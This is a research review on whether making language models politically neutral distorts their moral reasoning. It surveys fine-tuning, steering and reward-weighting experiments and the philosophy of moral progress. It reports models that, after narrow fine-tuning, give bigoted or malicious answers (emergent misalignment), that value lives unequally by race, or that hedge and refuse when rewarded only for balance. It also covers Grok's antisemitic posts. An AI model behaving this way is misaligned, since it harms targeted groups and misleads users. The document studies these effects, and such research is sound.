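*Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a model's moral stance also changes its politics. The researchers gave 12 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, answers to a moral questionnaire that either endorsed or rejected one value. The prompt presented these answers as the model's own. Each model then took the Political Compass Test, whose two axes run from −10 to 10. The table shows how far the average score moved when the answers endorsed a value instead of rejecting it.

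| Value | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.8 to the left | 3.7 towards libertarian |
| Fairness | 6.5 to the left | 3.9 towards libertarian |
| Loyalty | 1.8 to the right | 5.4 towards authoritarian |
| Authority | 2.9 to the right | 6.8 towards authoritarian |
| Purity | 0.6 to the right | 4.8 towards authoritarian |

Care and fairness moved the models left on both economic and social questions. Authority and purity moved them right mainly on social questions, with purity having almost no effect on economic ones. Endorsing utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, also moved the models about two points to the right and two points towards authoritarianism. Among 100 human participants, those who favoured utilitarian answers were also less left-wing and less libertarian than those who rejected them.

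These are large shifts, but they may come from what models have learned about people rather than from moral reasoning. A model that reads a questionnaire whose answers show strong respect for authority could infer that the respondent is a conservative and answer accordingly. In line with this explanation, authority moved the models 7.5 points on the social axis when they predicted another person's answers, compared with 6.8 when the answers were supposedly their own. The shift was 9.3 points when the models chose answers to win that person's vote. Yuan and colleagues accept that they cannot identify the mechanism from outputs alone.

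Yuan and colleagues also did not test whether changing a model's politics changes its moral judgment, which the distortion argument requires. They tested only the reverse. If models infer a whole personality from a few answers, pushing one towards conservative politics might well make it more deferential to authority.

### What removing a political direction would do

Suppose a developer removes a party direction from a model's activations. The effect on a moral score depends on the cosine between the two directions, if both have length 1:

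new moral score = old moral score − cosine × party score

In the two-number example, suppose the authority direction is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the party direction. The text with activations (2, 1), about a nurse who refuses a doctor's order, has an authority score of 2 and a party score of 2. Removing the party direction reduces the authority score to 2 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, although the story has nothing to do with political parties. If the party score were still 2, the authority score would fall only to 1.48 with a cosine of 0.26 and would not change with a cosine of zero. The care score could fall in the same way in texts that score as Democratic.

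A lower score might be a better judgment if the model had been giving authority too much weight because it associated obedience with one party. But the subtraction is the same whether or not the doctor's authority matters in this case. The operation does not distinguish the part of the overlap that has good reasons behind it from the rest, which is premise (2) of the distortion argument in mathematical form.

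Research on removing other concepts suggests that removing political bias could distort a model's moral judgment. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) cites several studies in which removing one concept also removed information that the model needed for its task. It proposes a method that protects the needed information, but someone must first specify what to protect. For moral judgment, that means deciding which moral distinctions to keep, and people who disagree about politics may disagree about that too.

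Removal may also fail to make a model neutral. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that the standard methods only prevent linear probes from finding a concept, and that more complex classifiers may still recover it. When Tam removed the party direction from Llama's activations, the model described Bernie Sanders neutrally but still called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". A developer could therefore remove some moral content while leaving some of the political slant.

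Nobody seems to have measured the overlap directly by finding party and moral directions in the same model and calculating the cosines between them. Tam found that steering the assistant towards the Democratic side changed its advice on where to live in the US to cities such as Portland and Seattle, while steering it towards the Republican side led it to suggest Omaha and Tulsa and put more emphasis on living costs. Its advice about cars and home energy hardly changed. The party direction evidently includes some tastes and priorities as well as policy, but choosing a city is not a moral judgment, so this is only indirect evidence about the overlap.

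The other evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who steered models from authority towards care and asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. If the moral and political directions overlapped as they do in people, the models should have moved towards the liberal end. Only four of the 14 did, while four hardly moved and six moved slightly the other way. Even at the strongest setting, the largest shift was about 0.14 points. The study's main text describes the political results as matching the theory, which greatly overstates them. Still, the weak result does not rule out overlap, because a single question is a noisy measure and assistants often learn to avoid describing their own politics.

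It should be possible to measure the cosine between a moral direction, such as care, and a party direction, since Tam studied Llama 3.1 8B and so did Yu and colleagues. But a low cosine would not rule out overlap. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated the same moral directions from two different sets of examples, the cosines between the matching directions were only 0.07 to 0.21. A more informative test would be to remove the party direction, give the model moral problems unrelated to party politics, and compare its reasoning with what happens after removing a random direction of the same size.

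Even that experiment's results would apply only to removing a direction. Neutrality training can change many directions at once, or leave most of them in place and change how the model uses them, so researchers also have to test how models behave after that training.

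## What else changed when researchers altered a model's politics

Nobody seems to have tested the distortion argument directly, by training a model to be politically neutral and comparing its moral reasoning before and after. But several research groups have changed a model's politics in other ways and checked what else changed. How much else changed depended heavily on the method they used.

### Two hundred answers about economics

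Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. They prepared three sets of answers to 200 economics questions, such as what determines the best tax base, and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. The right-coded answers warned that taxes on capital discourage investment, the left-coded answers favoured taxing capital and wealth, and the balanced answers weighed efficiency against fairness. All three sets used dry academic prose and contained nothing that a content filter would block.

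The researchers then questioned the models on ten subjects the training had not covered, including criminal justice, health and history before 1900. The original GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). On average, the right-coded training moved the answers 0.19 to the right and the left-coded training 0.17 to the left. After the right-coded training, views on criminal justice moved furthest, by 0.32. Tastes in food and holidays shifted too, but answers to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed.

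One of the ten subjects was moral reasoning. The table shows how far the moral answers moved from each model's starting point.

| Training data | Right-coded | Left-coded | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic answers | 0.15 right | 0.16 left | 0.03 right |
| The same content in a chatbot's style | 0.10 right | 0.15 left | 0.01 right |
| Business and finance advice | 0.08 right | 0.11 left | 0.01 right |
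| Academic answers mixed with ordinary assistant answers | 0.01 right | 0.06 left | not tested |
| Academic answers, used on Google's Gemma 3 12B | 0.02 right | 0.09 left | 0.05 right |

The shifts of 0.01 are too small to distinguish from no change. The grader probably doesn't explain the other shifts, at least for GPT-4.1, because a test without a grader gave similar results. When the models had to choose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to 20 moral questions, the left-coded model chose the left-coded answer 88% of the time and the right-coded model chose it 20% of the time.

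These figures measure the political lean of moral answers, not their quality. A model's score could move to the right by the same amount whether its answers had begun to give weight to loyalty or to overlook a victim. The experiment therefore shows that political training on one subject can affect a model's moral answers, which the distortion argument requires, but it doesn't show that the answers got worse.

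The finding also supports the opposite argument. The left-coded answers contained no arguments about punishment or duty, yet they moved the model's moral views as far as the right-coded answers did. Models may have acquired some of their existing moral lean in the same way, from left-leaning text on other subjects. If so, the fact that a model holds such a view would not be evidence that the view is correct.

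A company could cause such a shift by accident. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 50 answers about hiring, performance reviews and office policy, written in the style of a human-resources consultant who stresses inclusion. The model's views on the ten unrelated subjects moved 0.15 to the left on average, almost as far as after fine-tuning on left-coded economics. Ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed these shifts. The original model solved 94.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, and all the politically fine-tuned versions scored within one percentage point of that.

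### What balanced answers did

Training on balanced academic answers was the closest this study came to neutrality training, and it moved GPT-4.1 to the right on all ten subjects. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-coded implications for this model. Another reading is that the balanced text pulled a slightly left-leaning model to the centre, since its average on economics went from 0.54 to 0.50, the exact middle of the scale. After training on the balanced answers, Gemma's average on the unrelated subjects fell from 0.58 to 0.52, a larger move than the right-coded answers produced.

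Balanced writing about taxes can move a model's answers on other subjects towards the midpoint, even though it contains no new arguments about those subjects. The effect on GPT-4.1's moral answers was small and may be limited to how the model answers, because an answer that lists both sides scores near 0.5 whatever the model would conclude if pressed.

More worryingly, the model with balanced academic training gave more extreme answers than the original model to 85 prompts designed to draw out racist, antisemitic and similar views. Some of the prompts state a bigoted claim as a shared assumption. A grader scored the answers from 0, for no extreme content, to 1. The original model scored 0.09, while the balanced and right-coded models both scored 0.28. In a rerun with more answers per prompt, the balanced model's score was still about twice the original's, and the right-coded model's was higher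 still.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training whatever the examples contain, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model fine-tuned on accurate food-safety advice scored 0.15, and one fine-tuned on left-coded economics in a chatbot's style scored 0.08. Perhaps a model trained to weigh both sides of tax policy treats a claim about race and intelligence as another two-sided debate. That would be the kind of damage expected under the distortion argument. The damage seems to appear only under pressure. When a prompt named a group and asked for the model's opinion of it, the balanced model gave no extreme answers.

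The right-coded model gave extreme answers to 28% of these simple questions, and to 70% of those about Jewish people. The grader applied the label "extreme" broadly. One of the answers that Graham and colleagues list is that low-skilled immigration lowers native workers' wages, a claim economists debate. But others are plainly worse, such as one about Asian people that attributes group differences in behaviour largely to heredity.

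The same right-coded model was almost perfectly neutral by one measure. Graham and colleagues gave the models 1,506 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and calculated how closely their answers matched those of Democrats and of Republicans, on a scale from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats by 0.047. Left-coded training increased the gap to 0.072, and right-coded training reduced it to 0.008. These shifts are much smaller than those in the graded answers, but a developer who judged neutrality by this measure would have chosen the right-coded model over the original.

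A model doesn't have to become more extreme to lose its lean. The version trained on right-coded answers in a chatbot's style was closer to Republicans by only 0.002, and 2% of its answers to the simple questions were extreme. The two training sets had the same political content, so the academic style must have contributed to the harm.

### Examples in a prompt

Developers can also change a model's politics through its system prompt, without training it. Graham and colleagues put five of the economics examples into GPT-4.1's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. Left-coded examples moved its moral answers 0.15 to the left, as far as fine-tuning had moved them. Right-coded examples did not move its moral answers, although fine-tuning had moved them 0.17 to the right in the same comparison. The right-coded prompt did shift the model's answers on economics,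 by about four fifths as much as fine-tuning.

The right-coded result is more relevant because most neutrality interventions push a left-leaning model to the right. This result suggests that an instruction can change a model's answers on one subject without changing its moral answers, even when training on the same material would change both.

In July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler, after xAI changed the model's instructions. The episode is a good reason to test new instructions before release, but it is not evidence that making a model neutral corrupts its moral judgment. It was a single incident, nobody compared otherwise identical versions of Grok with and without each change, and the changed instructions were not neutrality training.

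### Changing the reward for political arguments

A second large experiment found much less spread. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) wanted to adjust one part of a model's behaviour without changing the rest. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or helps someone do harm. Conservative and liberal argument had separate criteria, so an answer that developed both sides scored differently from one that developed neither.

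They worked with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and followed the same steps for each:

1. They collected several possible answers to each question, some arguing more strongly for the left and some for the right.
2. The model scored every answer on the 89 criteria that mattered most in these experiments.
3. The model also ranked a sample of the answers by how well they followed the constitution, and the researchers calculated the weights on the 89 criteria that best predicted its rankings. An answer's reward was the weighted sum of its scores.
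4. They changed the weights on the two political criteria, picked the answer with the highest new reward for each question, and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

The political adjustment was:

new reward = old reward + (β / 2) × σ × (conservative score − liberal score)

Here β is the strength of the adjustment and σ is the typical spread of the old rewards. If β is 1, an answer whose conservative score is two points above its liberal score gains one σ. A negative β favours liberal arguments. The other weights stay the same, so if two answers are equally conservative, the more honest or accurate one still gets the higher reward.

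The models' lean moved as intended. The training questions covered 18 political topics, and the lean also shifted on seven topics the researchers had held back, including abortion, guns and race. The researchers could push Gemma and Qwen at least as far left or right as any existing model in the comparison. The harmfulness of the models' answers to dangerous requests stayed fairly stable. Scores on tests of general knowledge and following instructions were also broadly stable, though some fine-tuned models did worse than the originals.

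Politics and helpfulness were not completely separate. When Gaebler and colleagues raised the reward for being helpful, some models also became more liberal. The effect was strongest in Gemma when the reward also strongly favoured conservative arguments. The researchers had expected some interaction because judgments about harm, such as whether a model should help someone buy a gun, are partly political.

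However, the grader scored how far an answer advanced a harmful request and was instructed to ignore whether the answer was morally framed, so its scores don't measure moral judgment. A model that refuses to explain how to stalk a former partner gets the best possible score. We can infer very little from that refusal about how the model would advise a woman who asks whether she must look after the father who beat her. Her question isn't dangerous, so good and bad advice could both receive a low harm score.

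Some of the 329 criteria concern moral judgment, but Gaebler and colleagues did not report how the political changes affected them. They have released all 445 of their fine-tuned models, so other researchers could now test the models' moral reasoning. That would not take much work, because the models already differ in their political weights and in little else.

### Why both results can be right

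The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, political training spread to political topics outside the training data. Gaebler and colleagues found a shift on abortion, so at least some moral opinions almost certainly changed. The models' responses to dangerous requests stayed stable in their study, and the closest test in the other study gave a similar result. Graham and colleagues used 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored how firmly the model pushed back. The score was 0.74 for the original model and 0.82 after both the right-coded and the left-coded academic training. However, it fell to 0.51 after right-coded business advice, so the two studies do not fully agree.

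The choice of model may explain part of the remaining difference. Both groups used Gemma 3 12B, and the economics answers had much less effect on it than on GPT-4.1.

The training data probably explain more. Fine-tuning makes the example answers more probable. The model could learn 200 separate opinions about economics, or it could make one broader change, towards the kind of author who would write all 200. In the text that models learn from, people who oppose taxes on capital often favour harsher criminal sentences too, so this broader change would also affect the model's answers about sentencing, even though no example mentioned it.

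Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found direct evidence of this mechanism outside politics. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice, each in a single field. One trained on bad car maintenance advice answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after training, and found several features that represented unsavoury characters. Adding the most influential feature to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed such answers. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

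Nobody has yet found the corresponding features in the economics models, so the explanation for those models rests on their behaviour. It fits well with another experiment by Graham and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers about music in the voice of a snobbish lover of the classics. The model moved to the right on personal relationships but to the left on the environment. A simple shift along a left-right axis would not produce that pattern, but taking on the views of a particular kind of person, such as an elderly professor, might.

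Another experiment fits less well. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry expected the Southern-team copy to become conservative and the coastal-team copy liberal. Both copies changed their political answers, but in much the same way and with no clear tilt to either side. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both also supported abortion.

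The training may have just taught the models to voice opinions, or made them less coherent. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9. The fine-tuned models occasionally gave it 1, and when Terry asked the Southern model to explain that score, one of its replies was that marriage equality is a basic human right. This is a fault in moral judgment, because the verdict contradicts the reason. A political test that averaged the answers could miss it, since random errors to the left and right cancel out. Training a third copy to name its favourite colours would show whether sport had anything to do with the changes.

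The inferred-character account also explains why Gaebler and colleagues saw less spread. Of their 2,500 training examples, only 1,000 were political, while 1,000 were harmful requests and 500 were ordinary instructions. The political weights would have had little effect on which answers were chosen for the harmful requests, since those answers contain few political arguments. The model was therefore trained on conservative answers about taxes alongside the usual answers to people planning a crime. If it inferred a character from these examples, the character was a conservative who treats dangerous requests much as the original model did.

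The right-coded economics answers differed from GPT-4.1's normal answers in tone, vocabulary and attitude as well as politics, and the model could learn from all of these differences. Gaebler and colleagues used separate criteria, changing the reward for political argument while keeping the rewards for honesty, accuracy and avoiding harm. This limited what else could change along with the politics.

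Graham and colleagues' results with mixed training data support this explanation. When they added an ordinary assistant answer about programming or everyday tasks for every economics answer, the left-coded model's average shift on unrelated subjects halved, and the right-coded model's nearly disappeared. Examples of good moral reasoning might protect a model's moral judgment better, but someone would have to choose them, and people who disagree about a model's political lean would disagree about some of the choices.

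A fair test of the explanation would use one model and one set of outcomes. Researchers could fine-tune one version of Gemma on the economics answers alone and another on the same answers plus Gaebler and colleagues' harmful requests, then test both on the moral questions and the dangerous requests. If the inferred character is responsible, adding the harmful requests should keep responses to dangerous requests stable but do less to keep the moral answers from changing, because the added examples contain little moral argument.

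### Steering away from political words

Of the experiments so far, only the balanced economics answers were meant to make a model neutral. *Steering Towards Fairness* (Nadeem, Dras and Naseem, 2025) also aimed at neutrality, but it steered the models' activations instead of retraining them. It used pairs of opposing statements based on the Political Compass Test to find political directions in two small models, one from DeepSeek and one from Mistral. Steering along a combination of these directions reduced measured bias by up to 60% on social questions. The combination had almost no effect on economic questions, though steering along a direction from a single layer reduced bias there by about 30%.

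The main measure of bias was a count of keywords. For social questions, the progressive words included "equality", "rights", "justice" and "fair", and the conservative words included "traditional", "heritage" and "moral". The score was:

bias = (progressive words − conservative words) / (all listed words in the answer)

The sentence "Slavery violated people's rights and denied them justice" contains two progressive words and no conservative ones, so its bias is 1, the maximum. "Slavery was a moral outrage" scores −1, the maximum in the other direction. "Slavery was a complicated institution" contains no listed words and scores 0. A model that moved from the first sentence to the third would have eliminated its bias by this measure, but its answer would be much worse.

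Nadeem and colleagues did not report an example like this, and they had other evidence that the steering worked. In Urdu, a separate measure of how strongly the models agreed or disagreed with the statements also moved towards zero. But their check for side effects could not have detected moral damage, because it scored answers on length, repetition and grammar. A fluent defence of cruelty could have received full marks. They warn that steering may suppress legitimate perspectives.

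This is premise (2) of the distortion argument. "Justice" and "rights" are more common in progressive writing, but people also need such words to explain why something is wrong. An intervention that treats them as symptoms of bias cannot distinguish their use in slogans from their use in moral reasoning.

### Training a model to value lives equally

Some of the values models start with are hard to defend. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fit a utility function to these choices, which assigns each outcome a number so that the model usually prefers the outcome with the higher number. This worked well for the largest models because their choices were consistent enough. Fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed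 a loop, in which a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The same method can estimate how many deaths in one group a model treats as equal to one death in another. Mazeika and colleagues found that models valued lives unequally according to nationality. Forced choices can exaggerate a model's views, as they do in political questionnaires, but few people on either side of politics would call it morally sound to value lives this way. A model's moral judgment before an intervention is therefore not a safe standard for its judgment afterwards.

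Mazeika and colleagues proposed changing such values directly by training the model's choices rather than the opinions it expresses. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, the small model in which Tam later studied the party direction. They simulated a citizens' assembly and trained the model to choose as the assembly would. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to situations outside the training data.

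This method deliberately changes what a model concludes, so premise (3) is true of it by design. Whether the result is better depends on the assembly. Real citizens' assemblies hear evidence and argue before they vote, and their considered opinions may be a better guide than an ordinary poll. But any errors in how the simulation represents people will affect the simulated citizens' opinions, and agreement with them is still a measure of opinion. Lower political bias does not show that the model values lives more equally or reasons better about who should be saved.

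A later experiment did check how the model valued lives. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained Qwen3-14B to treat mirrored political requests alike. Their example of unequal treatment comes from GPT-5.5, which wrote a long critique of Christianity on request but declined to make a blanket attack on Islam and offered a much narrower critique. The training used about 1,000 prompts and rewarded balanced framing and substantial help with the request. An AI grader scored framing by comparing each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them.

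Phan and colleagues had to reward the model for both balance and helpfulness. They explain that a model rewarded only for balance learns to hedge, refuse and present both sides without resolving anything, because that is the easiest way to sound balanced. A model rewarded only for helpfulness argues whatever the user wants. The researchers therefore multiplied the balance score by a helpfulness score, so that an evasive answer earned little however balanced it was. With both rewards, the model's score for even framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5% of the maximum, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

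The researchers then measured the model's exchange rates between lives, which the training had not covered. Before the training, the model valued the lives of all four non-white groups in the test well below those of white people. Afterwards, the gap was much smaller for all four. The model's valuations also became more equal across religions, political orientations and public figures.

This is the best evidence so far that neutrality training can improve a moral judgment. The training partly rewarded the midpoint, which is the most dangerous kind of neutrality training according to the distortion argument. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and the improvement was on a question that hardly divides the political sides. Neither party officially holds that lives differ in value by race, so moving towards the midpoint could not pull the model away from a well-supported answer.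 It could do so on the death penalty or factory farming, and Phan and colleagues did not test whether the model's conclusions on such questions improved or worsened.

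## Whether a political lean can track truth or moral progress

On questions that divide the political sides, the case against neutrality training depends on premise (1) of the distortion argument, that part of a model's lean is better supported by moral reasons than the midpoint is. One defense of this premise is that models lean left because they have learned the truth. Another is that moral opinion has been improving for centuries and the lean is in the same direction.

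### Training on true statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a model that learns to prefer truth also comes to prefer one side's politics. They studied reward models, which score answers during post-training. They first had three existing ones, trained on people's preferences, score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In one example from MIT News' *Study*, the left-leaning statement was that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one was that employers should decide. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

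People's preferences may themselves be political, so the researchers trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four collections: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that tempt models into common falsehoods, and simple facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini. One true statement was that the British Museum is in London, and one false statement was that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. The researchers trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, on each collection. Eleven of the 12 resulting reward models favoured the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually leaned further left.

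If the 12 results were independent, 11 would rarely fall on the same side by chance. But they all come from three base models and one set of political statements, so a quirk in the models or the statements could account for most of them.

Fulay and colleagues checked whether political content or style could explain the lean. Before training, they removed the political material, which made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model could give both lower scores for that reason. To test this, the researchers trained a crude model that uses only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean after training on the facts from GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain that result, but it did not match the results for the other three collections.

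GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have made the left's case more attractive, since it leaned left in Röttger and colleagues' tests. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy will create jobs, while the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. A reward model might score the first higher because it sounds more like a neutral description. Fulay and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a systematic difference in style.

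The lean may also predate the training on facts, because reward models can inherit values from the pretrained models they are built from. Researchers could check this by training a reward model on the same sentences with the "true" and "false" labels shuffled. If the lean remained, it would not have come from learning which sentences are true.

Later experiments suggest that a model can be accurate without leaning left. Gaebler et al. and Graham et al. pushed models to the right, and those models broadly kept their scores on knowledge or mathematics.

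### From facts to values

Even if learning facts did make models lean left, the lean could still be morally mistaken. Fulay and colleagues' truth-trained models favoured the left most strongly on labour unions, but favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty. If a model that has learned facts such as the location of the British Museum gives executions a higher score, that is not a reason to support executions, and the same model's score for labour unions is no better as evidence.

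A disagreement about paid family leave is partly factual, since people can find out how many parents go back to work too early and how many small firms would struggle with the cost. But two people who agree on all the figures may still disagree about whether a parent's time with a new baby matters more than an employer's freedom to set terms. True statements about unrelated subjects, such as rivers and museums, have no bearing on that disagreement.

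Facts can support premise (1) when one side's position rests on a factual mistake. If a party opposed a vaccine because it wrongly believed the vaccine caused a disease, a model that leaned towards the other party on this issue would be right. But a defender of the premise has to make this argument separately for each issue, and it will not cover disputes in which both sides agree on the facts.

### Moral progress and Huemer's argument

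Moral progress is improvement in moral belief or practice. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell concentrate on one kind, gains in inclusivity, in which people extend moral concern to those they used to exclude. The abolition of slavery is an example. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it is widespread and stable only in favourable conditions, and they think it can erode if life becomes harsh again. The most recent moral opinion is therefore not always the best.

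To call a change an improvement, one needs a standard, and people on different political sides have different standards. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, tries to support one standard with evidence from history. Huemer calls a moral outlook liberal if it recognises people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. The argument can be set out in five steps:

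1. Over the centuries, moral views in many societies have become more liberal.
2. The changes on different issues fit together as parts of one outlook.
3. If liberal values are correct and people have some ability to recognise moral truths, we should expect a shift like this.
4. Rival explanations have to treat much of the shift as a coincidence.
5. So liberal values are probably correct.

There is plenty of evidence for (1). Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are now. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country. Huemer supports (2) by pointing out that these changes all express equal respect for persons. If values had drifted at random, we would expect some to have moved the other way.

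For (3), Huemer compares ethics with science. Ancient societies had very different beliefs about where the Earth came from, but astronomers around the world now agree. Moral views could converge similarly, even if most people mostly believe what their society taught them. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest, and they notice some of their society's errors. John Locke argued for religious toleration in the 17th century but refused to extend it to atheists. Once people had accepted toleration among believers, reformers could argue for including atheists too. Huemer expects such reformers to win more often than not, because they tend to reason better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions.

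Huemer argues that slavery's injustice can help explain why it ended, even if injustice can't cause anyone to repeal a law, since an explanation need not name a cause. If moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and slavery is unjust, people will probably come to see that it is. Because people also tend to abolish practices they consider seriously unjust, abolition is then predictable.

Huemer defends (4) by arguing against the rival explanations. Genetic change is far too slow to explain why Americans ended legal segregation in the 1960s. Culture explains why a child today grows up believing that slavery is wrong, but not why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Industry may have made slavery less profitable, but then separate causes would be needed to explain why women won the vote and torture was discredited at around the same time.

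### Economic causes and the winners' history

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that there is less coincidence to explain than Huemer thinks, because the changes influenced one another. American campaigners for racial equality and for sexual equality both appealed to rights. India's independence movement inspired others. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together, after a war that had affected most of them. Many societies also became richer, healthier and better educated over the same period, which may have made violence less attractive.

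Slavery is Hopster's strongest example. People had argued against it long before the abolition movement gathered strength, so if recognising the injustice had been enough, abolition should have come earlier. Hopster cites historical work by Nigel Pleasants, who concludes that the movement could succeed only once wage labour offered a competitive alternative.

A defender of Huemer could accept this history and say that wage labour removed a bias. Planters gained too much from slavery to make a considered judgment about it, and so did the merchants and politicians who depended on them. Once they no longer needed slavery, they could consider the old arguments fairly. The economic history is consistent with this account, but explaining that history doesn't require moral truth.

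*A debunking explanation for moral progress* (Cofnas, 2019) proposes two causes of the trend toward liberal values that would operate whether or not those values were correct. One is self-interest, since most people in a brutal hierarchy dislike being abused and push for better treatment whenever they can. The other is that people find it easier to empathise with others and harder to tolerate violence as societies become safer and richer. Self-interest cannot be the full explanation, because concern for animals has grown and animals cannot campaign. Empathy might explain that concern, but Cofnas argues that empathy evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth. He concludes that the liberal trend is not good evidence for moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, but does not claim to have refuted it.

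Another objection is that the winners of past conflicts decide what counts as moral progress. If the fascist powers had won the Second World War, their historians might have described a long trend towards hierarchy and called it progress. Hopster thinks the liberal trend partly reflects selective examples and a Western perspective, but is too marked to dismiss as a fluke. Huemer's argument partly answers the objection. He says we would expect culture and evolution to produce moral views that favour one's own group, whereas liberal values condemn that favouritism. But a view can oppose one bias and still serve someone's interests, as equality serves a majority with little power. It would help to know whether a model trained only on texts from before abolition could reason its way to the conclusion that slavery is wrong.

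### What "liberal" leaves open

Even if Huemer is right, his conclusion is about liberal values in a very broad sense, not about the left. Both major American parties have inherited those values. Neither wants to bring back slavery, torture suspected witches or take the vote from women, so a model at the midpoint between them would reject these things too.

Huemer's definition does not settle many of the disputes between the parties, because each side can appeal to the same liberal values. Opponents of abortion claim that a fetus is a person's moral equal, while supporters of abortion rights say that forcing a woman to continue a pregnancy violates her dignity. One side objects to high taxes as coercion, and the other thinks a society of equals would not leave its poor without medicine.

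Huemer's account of reform does give premise (1) some support. If people rarely move far from what their society already believes, average opinion will usually lag behind the truth. In the United States in 1850, a compromise between abolitionists and slaveholders would have kept many people enslaved, and a model that leaned towards the abolitionists would have been right to do so. Some present disputes may be like that one, but it is hard to tell which. People on both sides of the abortion debate, for example, compare themselves to the abolitionists.

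### Predicting where opinion will go

The arguments available to each side might help identify such disputes. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a 2019 study in which Pontus Strimling and colleagues examined 74 issues. Opinions more closely connected to arguments about harm and fairness were more likely to gain support, and gained it faster. Support for gay rights grew quickly because the arguments for same-sex marriage appeal to fairness, while those against it appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moved more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments.

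In *Trends in public opinion*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues attribute the pattern to a difference in which arguments influence liberals and conservatives. Arguments about harm and fairness influence both groups, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity tend to influence only conservatives. (Here "liberal" means someone influenced only by arguments about harm and fairness, which is narrower than Huemer's sense.) Liberals therefore change their opinions first, and conservatives follow because they meet more and more people who hold the new opinion.

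The theory has a simple mathematical form. Take the opinion with the better arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, and let *l*, *c* and *p* be the shares of liberals, conservatives and the whole population who hold it. Let *a* be the size of its advantage, from 0 to 1, and *k* the chance in each round that a person hears an argument that could change their mind. Then:

change among liberals = k × [p(1 − l) − (1 − a) × l(1 − p)]

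change among conservatives = k × (p − c)

The first term in the brackets represents liberals who adopt the opinion, and the second represents those who abandon it. Suppose half the population is liberal and half is conservative, half of each group holds the opinion, *a* is 0.4 and *k* is 0.1. In the first round, support among liberals rises from 50% to 51%. Support among conservatives stays at 50%, because equal numbers switch each way. But 50.5% of the population now holds the opinion, so support among conservatives rises by 0.05 percentage points in the second round.

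*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory on 33 issues in 94 societies. The researchers asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each side, and compared the answers with decades of opinion surveys. The correlation between an opinion's advantage and its change in popularity was 0.63. The theory also assumes that some arguments move only some people. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested this assumption by giving 375 people arguments about nine issues. The results supported it, though those of earlier experiments were mixed.

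Some opinions moved in ways that few people would call progress. Across 35 countries, the odds of saying that parents can be justified in beating their children rose by about 15% a decade, although the arguments from harm and fairness supported the opposite view. Across 16 countries, the odds of justifying keeping money one has found rose by about 40% a decade. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, which the theory also failed to predict. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration made people worry about its economic effects. That would fit Buchanan and Powell's view that people become less inclusive when they feel threatened.

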